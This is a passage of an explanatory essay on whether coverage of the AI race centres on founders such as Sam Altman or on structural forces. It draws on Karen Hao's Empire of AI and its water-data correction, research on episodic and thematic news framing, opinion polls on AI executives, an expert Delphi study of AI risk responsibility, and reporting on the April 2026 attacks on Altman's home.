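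The book also emphasizes competition. Hao describes how Baidu, trying to match ChatGPT, took chips from employees who were using AI to develop drugs and gave them to the chatbot team. But she doesn't think any of this had to happen. She attributes today's AI to "thousands of subjective choices" by people who had the power to make them. A strictly structural writer would call those people replaceable, but Hao can't, because her hope for a different kind of AI depends on their having been able to choose differently. If they could, the people who made the choices matter, and OpenAI's chief executive is an obvious person to write about.

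Publishers also use Altman to sell *Empire of AI*. The American subtitle is *Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*. Penguin Random House advertises the inside story of his dismissal as a revelation of "who the people controlling this technology really are", then adds that the book "isn't just the story of a single company". The British hardback, published by Penguin, is subtitled *Inside the reckless race for total domination*, which names nobody. So publishers don't always insist on a protagonist, and can use a race to sell a book instead.

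### What reviewers took from it

Some reviewers finished Hao's book angry mainly at individuals. Isenegger (2026), in *Guest Book Review*, recommends it for explaining how "the grotesque actions of men like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" led to the present. Isenegger, who teaches computer science at a California university, thinks Altman deserves the attention because OpenAI influences the rest of the industry so much. But she also credits Hao with giving her a more global understanding of AI's dangers and linking them to the history of colonialism. The Position Papers reviewer writes at length about Altman's sports cars and private jet, and considers Hao unfair to the industry because every industry harms the environment.

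The Reformed Journal reviewer drew nearly the opposite lesson. He suspects that men like Altman promote themselves as unique visionaries because they know they are as replaceable as the Venezuelans who label their data. The same reporting can therefore support either kind of account, though a handful of reviews can't show what most readers concluded.

Deck thinks the book's structure is partly responsible. He finds the empire thesis compelling but writes that it often recedes while Hao returns to intrigues at OpenAI's offices. Tom Johnson, a technical writer, says in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* that Hao "needs a supervillain for her empire argument", though he finds her evidence about Altman compelling. He isn't sure that the workers whose stories she tells are typical.

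Hao's argument doesn't depend on a villain. Google, not OpenAI, proposed the data center in Chile that she writes about, in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The platform where Winnie waited for work belonged to a contractor that served much of the industry. Hao's remedies don't require replacing Altman either. She wants stronger privacy and transparency laws, minimum pay and decent conditions for data workers, and public funding for other kinds of AI research.

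Johnson's more serious objection is that Hao doesn't explain how her alternative would survive. Hao favors smaller systems for particular tasks, such as a speech recognition tool that helps a community preserve the Māori language. Johnson replies that OpenAI also began with generous aims and gave many of them up because it needed money and computing power. Hao's other favorite example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, shows that a specialized model can do important science with relatively few chips. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, a laboratory owned by one of the companies she calls empires.

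### The water figures

The most serious known error in *Empire of AI* is in its reporting on resources. Hao wrote that Google's proposed data center in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's whole population. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, challenged the number in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.)

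Hao first replied that most of Masley's criticisms reflected philosophical differences, but she also gave him her source, the municipal water agency's answer to a freedom of information request. The agency had reported that residents used about 5.1 million liters of water in 2019, but it had written "liters" where it meant cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. At 5.1 million liters, each of Cerrillos's roughly 88,000 residents would have used less than a cup a day.

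Hao acknowledged the mistake on Twitter in November 2025 (WIRED, 2025). The next month, Hao (2025) published a correction, took full responsibility and accepted that checking the numbers would have prevented the mistake. Google's plans allowed the data center to draw 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year, compared with 5.10 billion for the residents. Hao now writes that the data center could use more water than the entire population.

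Masley thinks this is still far too high. He estimates that the data center would use about 22 percent as much water as the residents, and 3 percent of what the municipal system supplies. Hao prefers the permitted maximum because experts disagree on how much to subtract from it and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked the regional government of Aragon, Spain, to raise the limit for three existing data centers by 48 percent. Hao's new sentence is defensible because it says "could", but it compares the most a company is allowed to take with what residents actually used, and readers may easily mistake it for a forecast.

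She also corrected a passage that said AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. The estimate was for withdrawal, which includes water that returns to its source, and not all of that water is fresh.

The corrections don't affect the reporting on Kenyan workers, but they weaken the Chilean example a lot. A data center that used a thousand times as much water as a town would be a disaster for the town, while one that uses a fifth as much, or even the same amount, is a very large water customer. Reporting on leaders also contains errors, such as Isaacson's about Starlink. But an outsider could find Hao's error by checking a document and doing some arithmetic, and readers can seldom check an anonymous account of a meeting that way.

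### Reporting on data centers, debt and labor

Plenty of journalism about AI isn't about founders. In her correction, Hao recommends three investigations from 2025. Bloomberg reported on AI's water use in places short of water, the Guardian on data centers planned for some of the world's driest areas, and the New York Times on protests from Mexico to Ireland. She also told Scientific American about a Business Insider investigation that found utilities were abandoning renewable energy goals to supply data centers.

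Larger samples also suggest that coverage of AI's dangers isn't mainly about a few men. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to classify the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Broad risks to society again came first, but environmental risks, counted separately, came last of six categories. Neither study could collect articles behind paywalls, so both miss much of the financial press. Neither recorded whom the articles blamed, and a story about lost jobs can still blame Altman.

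Financial journalists have a dependable audience for structural reporting, such as the Financial Times report on OpenAI's revenue in October 2026, because investors can lose money if they don't know what AI companies owe. Data workers and towns near data centers can't pay for news in the same way, so reporting about them probably depends more on general newspapers, book publishers and nonprofits such as the Pulitzer Center, where Hao leads a program that trains journalists to cover AI. *Empire of AI* was a bestseller and won a National Book Critics Circle Award, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Empire of AI*, so many people will buy a book with chapters on Kenya and Chile. But we don't know how many would have bought it without the chapters on Altman.

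## Do personal and structural frames change whom people blame?

People who see Sam Altman's name in many AI stories may come to hold him responsible for the AI race, or may only learn who he is. Communication researchers have studied a similar question since the 1980s. They present an issue through either particular people and events (an episodic frame) or background conditions (a thematic frame), then ask participants who is responsible for it.

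### Iyengar's television experiments

In *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (1987), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar published early results on how television news affects people's explanations of national problems. According to a student's notes on the article, *Iyengar (1987) “Television News and Citizens’ Explanations of National Affairs”* (2008), participants watched seven news stories, one of which differed from group to group, and then answered open-ended questions.

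*Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) explains how Iyengar made his reports on poverty. He used footage of a particular person or family in financial trouble for the episodic report, and cut all mentions and images of individual victims from the thematic one. Similarly, one of his unemployment reports was about high unemployment and another was about an unemployed worker.

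Newspaper stories can differ in the same way. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017), a guide for people who campaign on social issues, gives two examples about childhood obesity. In one, English authorities consider taking custody of an eight-year-old boy who weighs 218 pounds. In the other, a government survey finds that the share of American school districts banning junk food from vending machines rose from 4 to 30 percent in six years. The first story makes a reader think about the boy's mother, and the second about schools.

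Iyengar found that viewers of thematic reports on poverty tended to hold society responsible, while viewers of episodic reports were more likely to hold poor people responsible. According to Gross's (2007) summary in *The Interaction of Priming and Framing in the Mass Media*, viewers blamed the poor person they saw more if she was a single mother, nonwhite or well educated, and blamed society more if the person was married, white or had little schooling.

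Iyengar (1996) argues in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that episodic coverage of poverty and terrorism leads viewers to explain both by what private individuals do and to overlook what governments do or fail to do. His book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (Iyengar) extends the research to crime, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales by Ronald Reagan's administration. Prinz's review of the book in the magazine Commonweal, also titled *Is Anyone Responsible?*, reports that episodic coverage of crime and terrorism raised support for the death penalty and military intervention. Episodic coverage of poverty reduced support for government programs and made viewers think better of leaders who wanted to cut them.

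Iyengar found that viewers who saw a story about an unemployed worker were more supportive of Reagan than those who saw a report on high unemployment. Reagan, however, had assumed that voters would blame him more for one sad case than for an abstract report. Ostfeld and Mutz recount his irritation at a network interview with an unemployed man, "some fellow out in South Succotash".

### Problems with the early evidence

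Iyengar used real television news, so his episodic and thematic reports differed in more than whether they featured a person. Ostfeld and Mutz give the example of a report about an unemployed Black man paired with a general report that did not describe who was out of work. If viewers of the first blamed the unemployed more, the cause could have been the focus on an individual or the viewers' attitudes toward Black men. The results also varied a lot by issue, and some were opposite to the expected direction. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, add that when episodic reports on poverty led viewers to blame the poor, the shift was not statistically significant.

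Iyengar thought that frames change whom people hold responsible, which then changes their opinions of policies and leaders. Ostfeld and Mutz also point out that the evidence for the second step was mostly correlational. People who blame the poor for poverty tend to oppose welfare spending, but they may blame the poor because they already oppose it.

Springer and Harwood tried to test the whole chain in one experiment. They gave students one of three articles arguing for the abolition of Social Security, the American public pension program. The articles were about equally long, gave the same background and made the same number of arguments. One featured a 73-year-old chief executive retiring by choice after 47 years of work. Another featured a 65-year-old whose memory problems were forcing him to retire, and the third used statistics instead of a person. A control group read about personality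 genes in bees. The 197 students whose answers counted then rated, from 1 to 5, how much responsibility older people and the government have for paying for retirement. Their average answers were:

| Article | Older people's responsibility | Government's responsibility | Support for Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring chief executive | 4.12 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Worker with memory problems | 3.87 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
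| Statistics | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.81 |
| Bees | 3.96 | 3.39 | 3.74 |

Students who read about the chief executive held older people more responsible, and the government less responsible, than students who read the statistics did, as Iyengar would have predicted. But on both ratings, the students who read about the chief executive did not differ significantly from students who read about bees. The statistics may have changed opinion on individual responsibility at least as much as the personal story did, by drawing attention away from individuals.

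The story about the worker with memory problems fits Iyengar's theory less well. It reduced support for Social Security about as much as the chief executive's story did, without significantly changing whom students held responsible. Even for the chief executive's story, Springer and Harwood calculate that changed views of older people's responsibility accounted for only about 24 percent of the effect on support for the program, and changed views of the government's responsibility for about 19 percent. Personal stories evidently persuade people in other ways too. Readers may pay more attention to them or argue with them less.

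### When personal stories help the person shown

Several later studies found nearly the reverse of Iyengar's pattern. *Political news with a personal touch* (Boukes and colleagues, 2015), an experiment with television news, found that human-interest stories led viewers to hold the government more responsible for the problem, which fits Reagan's instinct about the man in South Succotash. Those viewers then became less willing to accept government spending cuts on the problem.

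Geise and Maubach (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, found that blame for individuals and blame for politicians can rise together. They showed 143 people news about animal welfare and tracked their eye movements. People who saw the episodic version looked at it longer, assigned more responsibility to both individuals and politicians, and gave more support to stricter animal protection laws than people who saw the thematic version. Longer viewing went with stronger blame of politicians, which went with support for the laws. This finding matters for debates about AI because critics of founder-centered journalism sometimes write as though readers who blame Altman more must blame investors or regulators less.

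Both studies were experiments in which the researchers chose what people saw. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, studied news people had encountered in ordinary life. He linked an analysis of Dutch coverage of the 2009–2015 economic crisis to a survey that questioned the same 3,270 people more than once. People exposed to more episodic coverage became less likely to blame ordinary citizens for the crisis, again contrary to Iyengar. Episodic coverage also reduced blame of politicians and thematic coverage increased it, but both effects appeared mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

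The finding about right-wing citizens could help explain why experiments disagree, because a sample with many conservatives may produce a different average from one with few. It also fits Iyengar's claim that episodic news protects governments, at least for some of the audience. Linking news to a survey is more realistic than showing people a clip in a laboratory. But people choose their own news, so it is harder to tell whether the coverage changed their minds.

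Ostfeld and Mutz offer another explanation for the disagreement. People usually attribute their own troubles to circumstances and other people's troubles to character. When a person in the news resembles them, they look for causes in society, but when the person seems different, they look for personal faults. In an experiment on immigration policy with a national sample of white Americans, identifying victims increased support for policies to help them only when the victims were very similar to the audience, and reduced support when they were dissimilar.

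This may be a problem for journalists who write about poverty. *'I suppose language is important'*, a study of reporting on food poverty, found that journalists prefer to tell the story through single mothers and children because they think this has more impact. Yet Iyengar's episodic reports had increased individual blame the most when they were about single mothers. Even when a personal story wins sympathy, people don't necessarily support a change in policy.

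### When structural explanations fail to excuse

Thematic frames don't reliably protect individuals from blame either. *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities*, a review of health communication research, describes an experiment in which some participants read that anorexia comes from social pressures, such as media images of ideal bodies. Others read about genetic or environmental causes, or a mixture. Those who read about social pressures tended to accept that explanation, but they also considered people with anorexia more responsible and blameworthy than participants who read about genes did.

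The participants may have thought that people can resist the influence of a magazine but not that of a gene. If so, the structural explanation changed what they saw as the cause but still allowed them to blame the person. Accounts of the AI race often attribute it to pressures that a leader could at least try to resist, such as investors' expectations or a rival's launch. A reader who accepts that these pressures caused the race could still blame leaders for giving in to them.

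Some of the confusion comes from the word "episodic", which covers two choices a reporter makes. One is between a specific event and a lasting problem, and the other is between an individual's situation and the condition of society. Springer and Harwood cite an argument by Shah and colleagues that Iyengar mixed the two up. An article about the five days of the OpenAI board crisis, for example, covers a specific event but can explain it by employees' shares and Microsoft's investment. An article about Altman's honesty over twenty years covers a lasting pattern but explains it by one man's character. It isn't obvious which article is episodic in Iyengar's terms.

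### The size of framing effects

*Real, but Limited* (2022), by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, is the largest summary of framing experiments. They combined 138 experiments covering 64,083 participants and found average effects of d = 0.41 on political attitudes and d = 0.47 on emotions.

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In Springer and Harwood's experiment, people who read about the chief executive rated older people's responsibility at 4.12 on average, while those who read statistics rated it at 3.62. The standard deviation was 0.79 in both groups, so d is 0.50/0.79, or 0.63.

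A d of 0.41 is a moderate effect. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the frame will have a stronger opinion in its direction than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. A frame can therefore shift the average noticeably even though many people who saw it remain less convinced than many who didn't.

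Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had a negligible effect on political behavior, and that its effect on attitudes was small when people also met a competing frame. A profile that makes readers angrier at Altman may therefore not lead them to cancel ChatGPT or write to a legislator. People who follow AI news regularly will also meet competing frames, since stories about feuds run alongside stories about debt and data centers, often in the same newspaper. The average of 0.41 covers many kinds of frames and measures attitudes in general, so it is not an estimate of how much a founder profile changes blame.

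Personal stories hold people's attention. *Framed for You* (2026), a preregistered study with 395 participants, used articles on the effects of climate change in Africa. (Preregistered means the researchers published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.) Readers of the episodic article listed more thoughts about it and recalled more facts than readers of the thematic one, although the result for recall depended partly on how the researchers measured it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the effects on what people learned did not depend on which kind of story they preferred. The study did not measure blame, but it suggests that a reader might learn more about the AI industry from a story about one person than from a survey of the whole field, even if the story gives a narrower explanation.

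### Victims and people in charge

Nearly all the people in these news stories are ordinary people with a problem, such as a poor family, an unemployed man, or a pensioner. When Iyengar says that episodic news makes viewers blame the individual, he usually means they blame someone who is suffering. He worries about this because it lets powerful people escape responsibility.

A profile of Altman or Musk is about someone powerful, so if episodic frames make readers blame the person they see, it could increase accountability. Iyengar's findings on poverty can't show whether it does, but they are more useful for predicting reactions to a story about someone like Mophat Okinyi, the Kenyan data worker in Hao's book. If Ostfeld and Mutz are right about similarity, American readers who see little of themselves in Okinyi may be less moved to support protection for data workers than the story's editors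 hope.

Crime and terrorism are better comparisons, since news about them features people who cause harm. Ostfeld and Mutz also describe experiments by Small and Loewenstein on decisions to help or punish. People give more help to a single identified victim than to an abstract group. In one comparison, researchers described the victim of an untreatable disease as either "Jill" or "dozens of women" and kept everything else the same. People also punish a specific wrongdoer more severely than an abstract group of wrongdoers. By that logic, readers would want a heavier penalty for a named chief executive than for "the AI industry", even if both had done the same thing.

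But a closer look at a wrongdoer can have the opposite effect. Ostfeld and Mutz cite work by Zillmann and Brosius in which episodic stories about convicted criminals made people favor more lenient policies. Learning about a criminal's life may lead readers to consider the circumstances behind the crime. The tone of a portrait therefore probably matters as much as its focus on one person. Mallaby's sympathetic book about Hassabis and a hostile magazine profile of Altman are both founder-centered, but they could have opposite effects on whom readers blame.

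Founders also speak for themselves in profiles. Zillmann and Brosius found that people in a news story influence readers more when the reporter quotes them than when the reporter paraphrases them. An AI executive who tells an interviewer that competition leaves him no choice is giving a structural explanation in an episodic story. In Springer and Harwood's experiment, students moved toward the opinion of the retired chief executive they read about, although they did not much like him. Readers of a founder profile may likewise become more convinced that nobody is to blame for the AI race.

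### The romance of leadership

In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), the management scholar James Meindl and his colleagues Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argue that people tend to give leaders too much credit and blame, even when reporters don't encourage it. They argue that organizations are so complicated that observers can seldom tell what caused a result, and that faith in leaders makes the result easier to understand.

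Meindl and his colleagues first studied publications, including Wall Street Journal headlines about large American companies, and found that interest in leadership rose and fell with the performance of companies and the economy. In experiments, they then described a company's results to participants and asked how much its leader and other causes had contributed. Participants attributed more to the leader when results were very good or very bad than when they were middling. They had no extra information about what the leader had done, so the size of the outcome alone made the leader seem more important.

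Outcomes in AI are about as extreme as business outcomes get. OpenAI grew from a small nonprofit into a company worth over a trillion dollars, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that the technology could be catastrophic. The romance of leadership predicts that people will attribute both the success and the danger mainly to Altman, whatever frame a reporter uses. An article about OpenAI's contracts with Oracle might do little to change this, because a reader who already thinks of the company as Altman's will assume he made the deals.

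The theory concerns what people believe about leaders and doesn't prove that leaders are unimportant. Going by the research on company profits, Altman probably explains some of what OpenAI does, but not most of it.

### Blaming executives and companies

*Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reports an experiment on how people judge an executive who causes harm in pursuit of profit. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as possible, and the harm follows. Eighty-two percent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the program helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent. Only 23 percent said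 he had helped it intentionally, and people gave him much less praise than they gave the first chairman blame.

A structural writer might say that the chairman did what any chairman would do, since companies exist to make profits. Most people in the park evidently did not think this excused him. They thought the harm was intentional because he knew about it and went ahead anyway. Leaders of frontier developers have said publicly that their technology is dangerous, so they would find it hard to claim ignorance. Unlike Knobe's chairman, they say they care about the danger and are trying to reduce it, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce the blame they receive.

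People sometimes blame executives who had nothing to do with the harm. In *Blaming Leaders for Organizational Accidents* (2006), Yuriko Zemba, Maia Young and Michael Morris compared how Japanese and American participants judged managers after an accident. The Japanese participants were more willing to blame a manager who had played no part in causing it. They first judged the organization responsible and then extended that responsibility to the person who represented it, which Zemba and her colleagues call "proxy logic".

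Under proxy logic, a leader can be replaceable and still be to blame, because blame goes with the job. If Altman left OpenAI and one of its models caused a disaster a month later, his successor would be responsible. People who reason this way can accept a structural explanation of the race and still expect the chief executive to apologize or resign. So survey respondents who name Altman don't necessarily hold a founder-centered view of what caused the problem.

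Crisis researchers have also found that stories about victims can increase blame of a company. In *Framing Effect on the Public's Response to Crisis* (2006), Seung Ho Cho and Karla Gower compared news reports of corporate crises with and without human-interest details. The details produced a stronger emotional response. When the company had done something wrong, people with stronger emotions also held it more responsible. Companies are easy targets for this anger because readers can sympathize with an injured person and immediately see who caused the injury, whereas in a story about poverty they would have to work out who was responsible.

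### What the findings predict for AI

None of these experiments used news about AI executives, so applying them to the AI race requires some guesswork. The safest prediction is that a profile of a founder will hold readers' attention and give them a strong impression of the person. Identifying an executive as a wrongdoer is also fairly likely to make readers want a harsher penalty for him, because experiments on wrongdoers and Iyengar's work on crime both support this.

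Boukes and colleagues found that a personal story can make readers blame the government more, and Geise and Maubach found that it can make them blame both individuals and politicians more. A profile of Altman that describes how investors rewarded him might make readers angrier at both him and the investors. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that founder-centered journalism protects the system by distracting readers from it. There is also no good reason to expect structural reporting to make readers forgive the leaders.

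Repeated coverage may influence people more than any single story. Gross describes priming, in which frequent coverage of an issue makes people give it more weight when they judge public figures. The research she draws on concerns politicians, but it suggests that months of news about AI safety could lead people to judge Altman, Amodei and Musk by their safety records instead of their wealth or products. The students in Springer and Harwood's study, by contrast, answered questions after reading a single article.

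A direct test would give people articles with the same facts about a decision to release a model early. Some versions would attribute the decision to the chief executive's ambition, and others to a rival's launch and the company's debts. Each explanation would appear both with and without a portrait of the executive. Researchers would then ask separately who caused the early release, who deserves blame and who should prevent the next one. Opinion polls can show whom people already hold responsible, but not whether journalism influenced that view.

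## Whom do the public and experts hold responsible?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that many Americans dislike or distrust the people who run AI companies, but this is different from thinking that these people caused the AI race. Someone can dislike Musk for his politics, or consider Altman a liar, and still believe that any other chief executive would have built AI just as fast. It is also possible to admire Amodei but blame him for founding another competitor.

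### Opinions of Altman, Musk and Amodei

Altman's ratings depend heavily on whom pollsters ask and which answers they offer. Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group critical of big technology companies, published approval ratings for several chief executives that June. For a second poll, published in January (Tech Oversight, 2026), Morning Consult asked about 1,800 people for their "overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman". Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from April 21 to 23. Respondents rated how favorably they viewed each of several technology executives, or answered that they weren't familiar with the person. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?"

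| Poll | Positive about Altman | Negative about Altman | Neither, or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| January 2026 | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| April 2026 | 18% | 28% | 55% |
| August 2026 (ages 18–34) | 31% | 69% | none |

Public opinion of Altman probably didn't swing this much in 14 months. Between Tech Oversight's two polls, negative ratings of Mark Zuckerberg fell from 74 to 49 percent, an even bigger drop than Altman's, which suggests that the polls' methods differed. The August survey covered only young adults and seems to have given them no "don't know" option, since 35 percent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who did best, and the other 65 percent did not.

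More than three in four young adults said they didn't trust Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). He did worse than Altman or Musk, which is surprising given his reputation for caution. The result is hard to interpret. Some respondents may think his warnings are a sales pitch, but many may never have heard of him, and "don't trust" is a natural answer about a stranger who runs an AI company.

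In the same April survey, Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found that 47 percent viewed Musk unfavorably and 34 percent favorably. Only 2 percent weren't familiar with him, compared with 31 percent for Altman. Among people who had a favorable or unfavorable opinion, about 58 percent disliked Musk and 61 percent disliked Altman, so the two differ mainly in how well known they are. Because Verasight identified Musk by Tesla, SpaceX and X, respondents may have been thinking of his cars or his social network rather than AI.

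Verasight ran its survey less than two weeks after the New Yorker's investigation and the attacks on Altman's home had put him in the news. Nearly a third of adults still didn't know who he was, so they could hardly have blamed him by name.

### Trust in AI companies

Distrust of AI leaders as a group is much more common than dislike of Altman. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24 percent had some or a lot. Many people who have no opinion of Altman must therefore distrust AI leaders as a group, and their distrust can't come mainly from what they know about his character.

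A poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress addressed conduct more directly. Of 2,257 likely voters surveyed online on November 24 and 25, 2025, 12 percent trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety" and 70 percent distrusted them (Demand Progress, *National AI Toplines*, 2025). Most respondents judged that the companies neglect safety, but their answers don't show what they think causes the neglect. A voter who thinks Altman is reckless would give the same answer as one who thinks competition forces him to neglect safety.

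Other survey questions are too broad to show what people think of frontier developers. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79 percent of people aged 18 to 29 don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026), Bentley's partner in the survey, reports that this kind of trust has declined. But "businesses" includes banks that use AI to screen loan applications as well as the companies that build the models.

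Party loyalty also affects the answers. In May, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar shift. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were. The White House had changed hands in between, and people in both parties may have been reacting more to the industry's closeness to Donald Trump than to anything the companies had done about safety.

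The Rutgers survey also found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, although Republicans had become more confident in the technology.

### Who should keep AI safe

Polls show more clearly who the public thinks should fix the problem than who it thinks caused it. In an AP-NORC poll released in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents rated the government's role without comparing it with the companies', so this doesn't show that they absolve the companies.

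In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. That support is more impressive because the question included a drawback. CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults who should set the rules for AI. According to Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026), 40 percent chose the federal government, 36 percent chose an independent body of experts, and 8 percent chose to leave AI unregulated.

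Most Americans want AI companies to follow safety rules that someone else writes, but they don't think the government is doing its part well. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

None of these questions is about who started the race or who keeps it going. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose the agents. But those who chose humans may have been thinking of criminals, soldiers or governments rather than chief executives.

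Question wording matters less for general attitudes to AI. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one (37 percent in a recent Pew survey), but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate who is responsible for addressing each of 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The study, published in June, used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each item anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

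The researchers defined responsibility by three things:

- Obligation: how far an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- Capability: how far it has the specialized skills and resources to do so.
- Causal influence: how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Experts gave each kind of actor a single score for all three, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI and Google, received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored 4 or 5 for most of them. One expert wrote of governance actors, "It ultimately falls on them to protect the public." People affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

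Because one number covers all three parts of the definition, a 5 for a regulator may not mean the same as a 5 for a developer, a limitation Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Experts could give a regulator a 5 because it ought to act, and a developer a 5 because it builds the dangerous system. The study is therefore good evidence that experts want both groups to act, but weaker evidence about which group they think caused the danger.

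The experts also assessed racing as a separate risk, called "competitive dynamics", and ranked it among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7 percent. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the experts are specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join such a study. But the drop suggests that the experts think the consequences of competition can be at least partly controlled.

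The study rated seven kinds of organization or group and no individuals. Altman and Amodei both run general-purpose AI developers, so the scores can't show whether one is more responsible than the other. They also can't show how the experts would divide responsibility within a company among its chief executive, board and shareholders.

Investors aren't among the seven groups either, so the study is a poor test of the political economists' argument about capital. The nearest category is infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, and the experts gave them comparatively low scores. Those scores are hard to reconcile with Rikap's view that the cloud giants make the important decisions. However, the category covers Microsoft and Amazon only as suppliers and leaves out their part ownership of the laboratories they supply.

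### What companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (October 2026) compared the experts' ratings of responsibility with 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They found no apparent relationship between a company's rated responsibility for a risk and whether it acknowledged that risk. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

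Among the general-purpose developers in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only 15 percent acknowledged that it might pursue goals that conflict with human ones (misalignment). None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged in their reports that competition could make AI less safe, even though experts consider this one of the gravest risks.

A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be acting on it. Lawyers may advise against admitting a risk, and 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some precaution, though they rarely said which risk it addressed. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues chose the companies in December 2025. Altman and Amodei have both publicly warned about the dangers of AI, so the findings may not apply to their companies, the two that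 founder-centered writers discuss most.

### The April 2026 attacks on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a few days after the New Yorker published its investigation into Altman's honesty, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). Two days later, two other people allegedly fired at the house from a car. Authorities caught them too, but it was unclear whether they had meant to target Altman (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*).

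Within hours of the first attack, Altman suggested a connection between it and press coverage. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes his statement, which mentions "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". He wrote that someone had told him the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and put him in more danger. He had brushed this aside, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He didn't say that the suspect had read the article, and his only evidence was that the attack followed it.

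Authorities described a different motive. According to court documents, the suspect was carrying a text that opposed AI and the executives of AI companies, threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction". Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the text listed other AI executives by name. The campaign group PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the violence.

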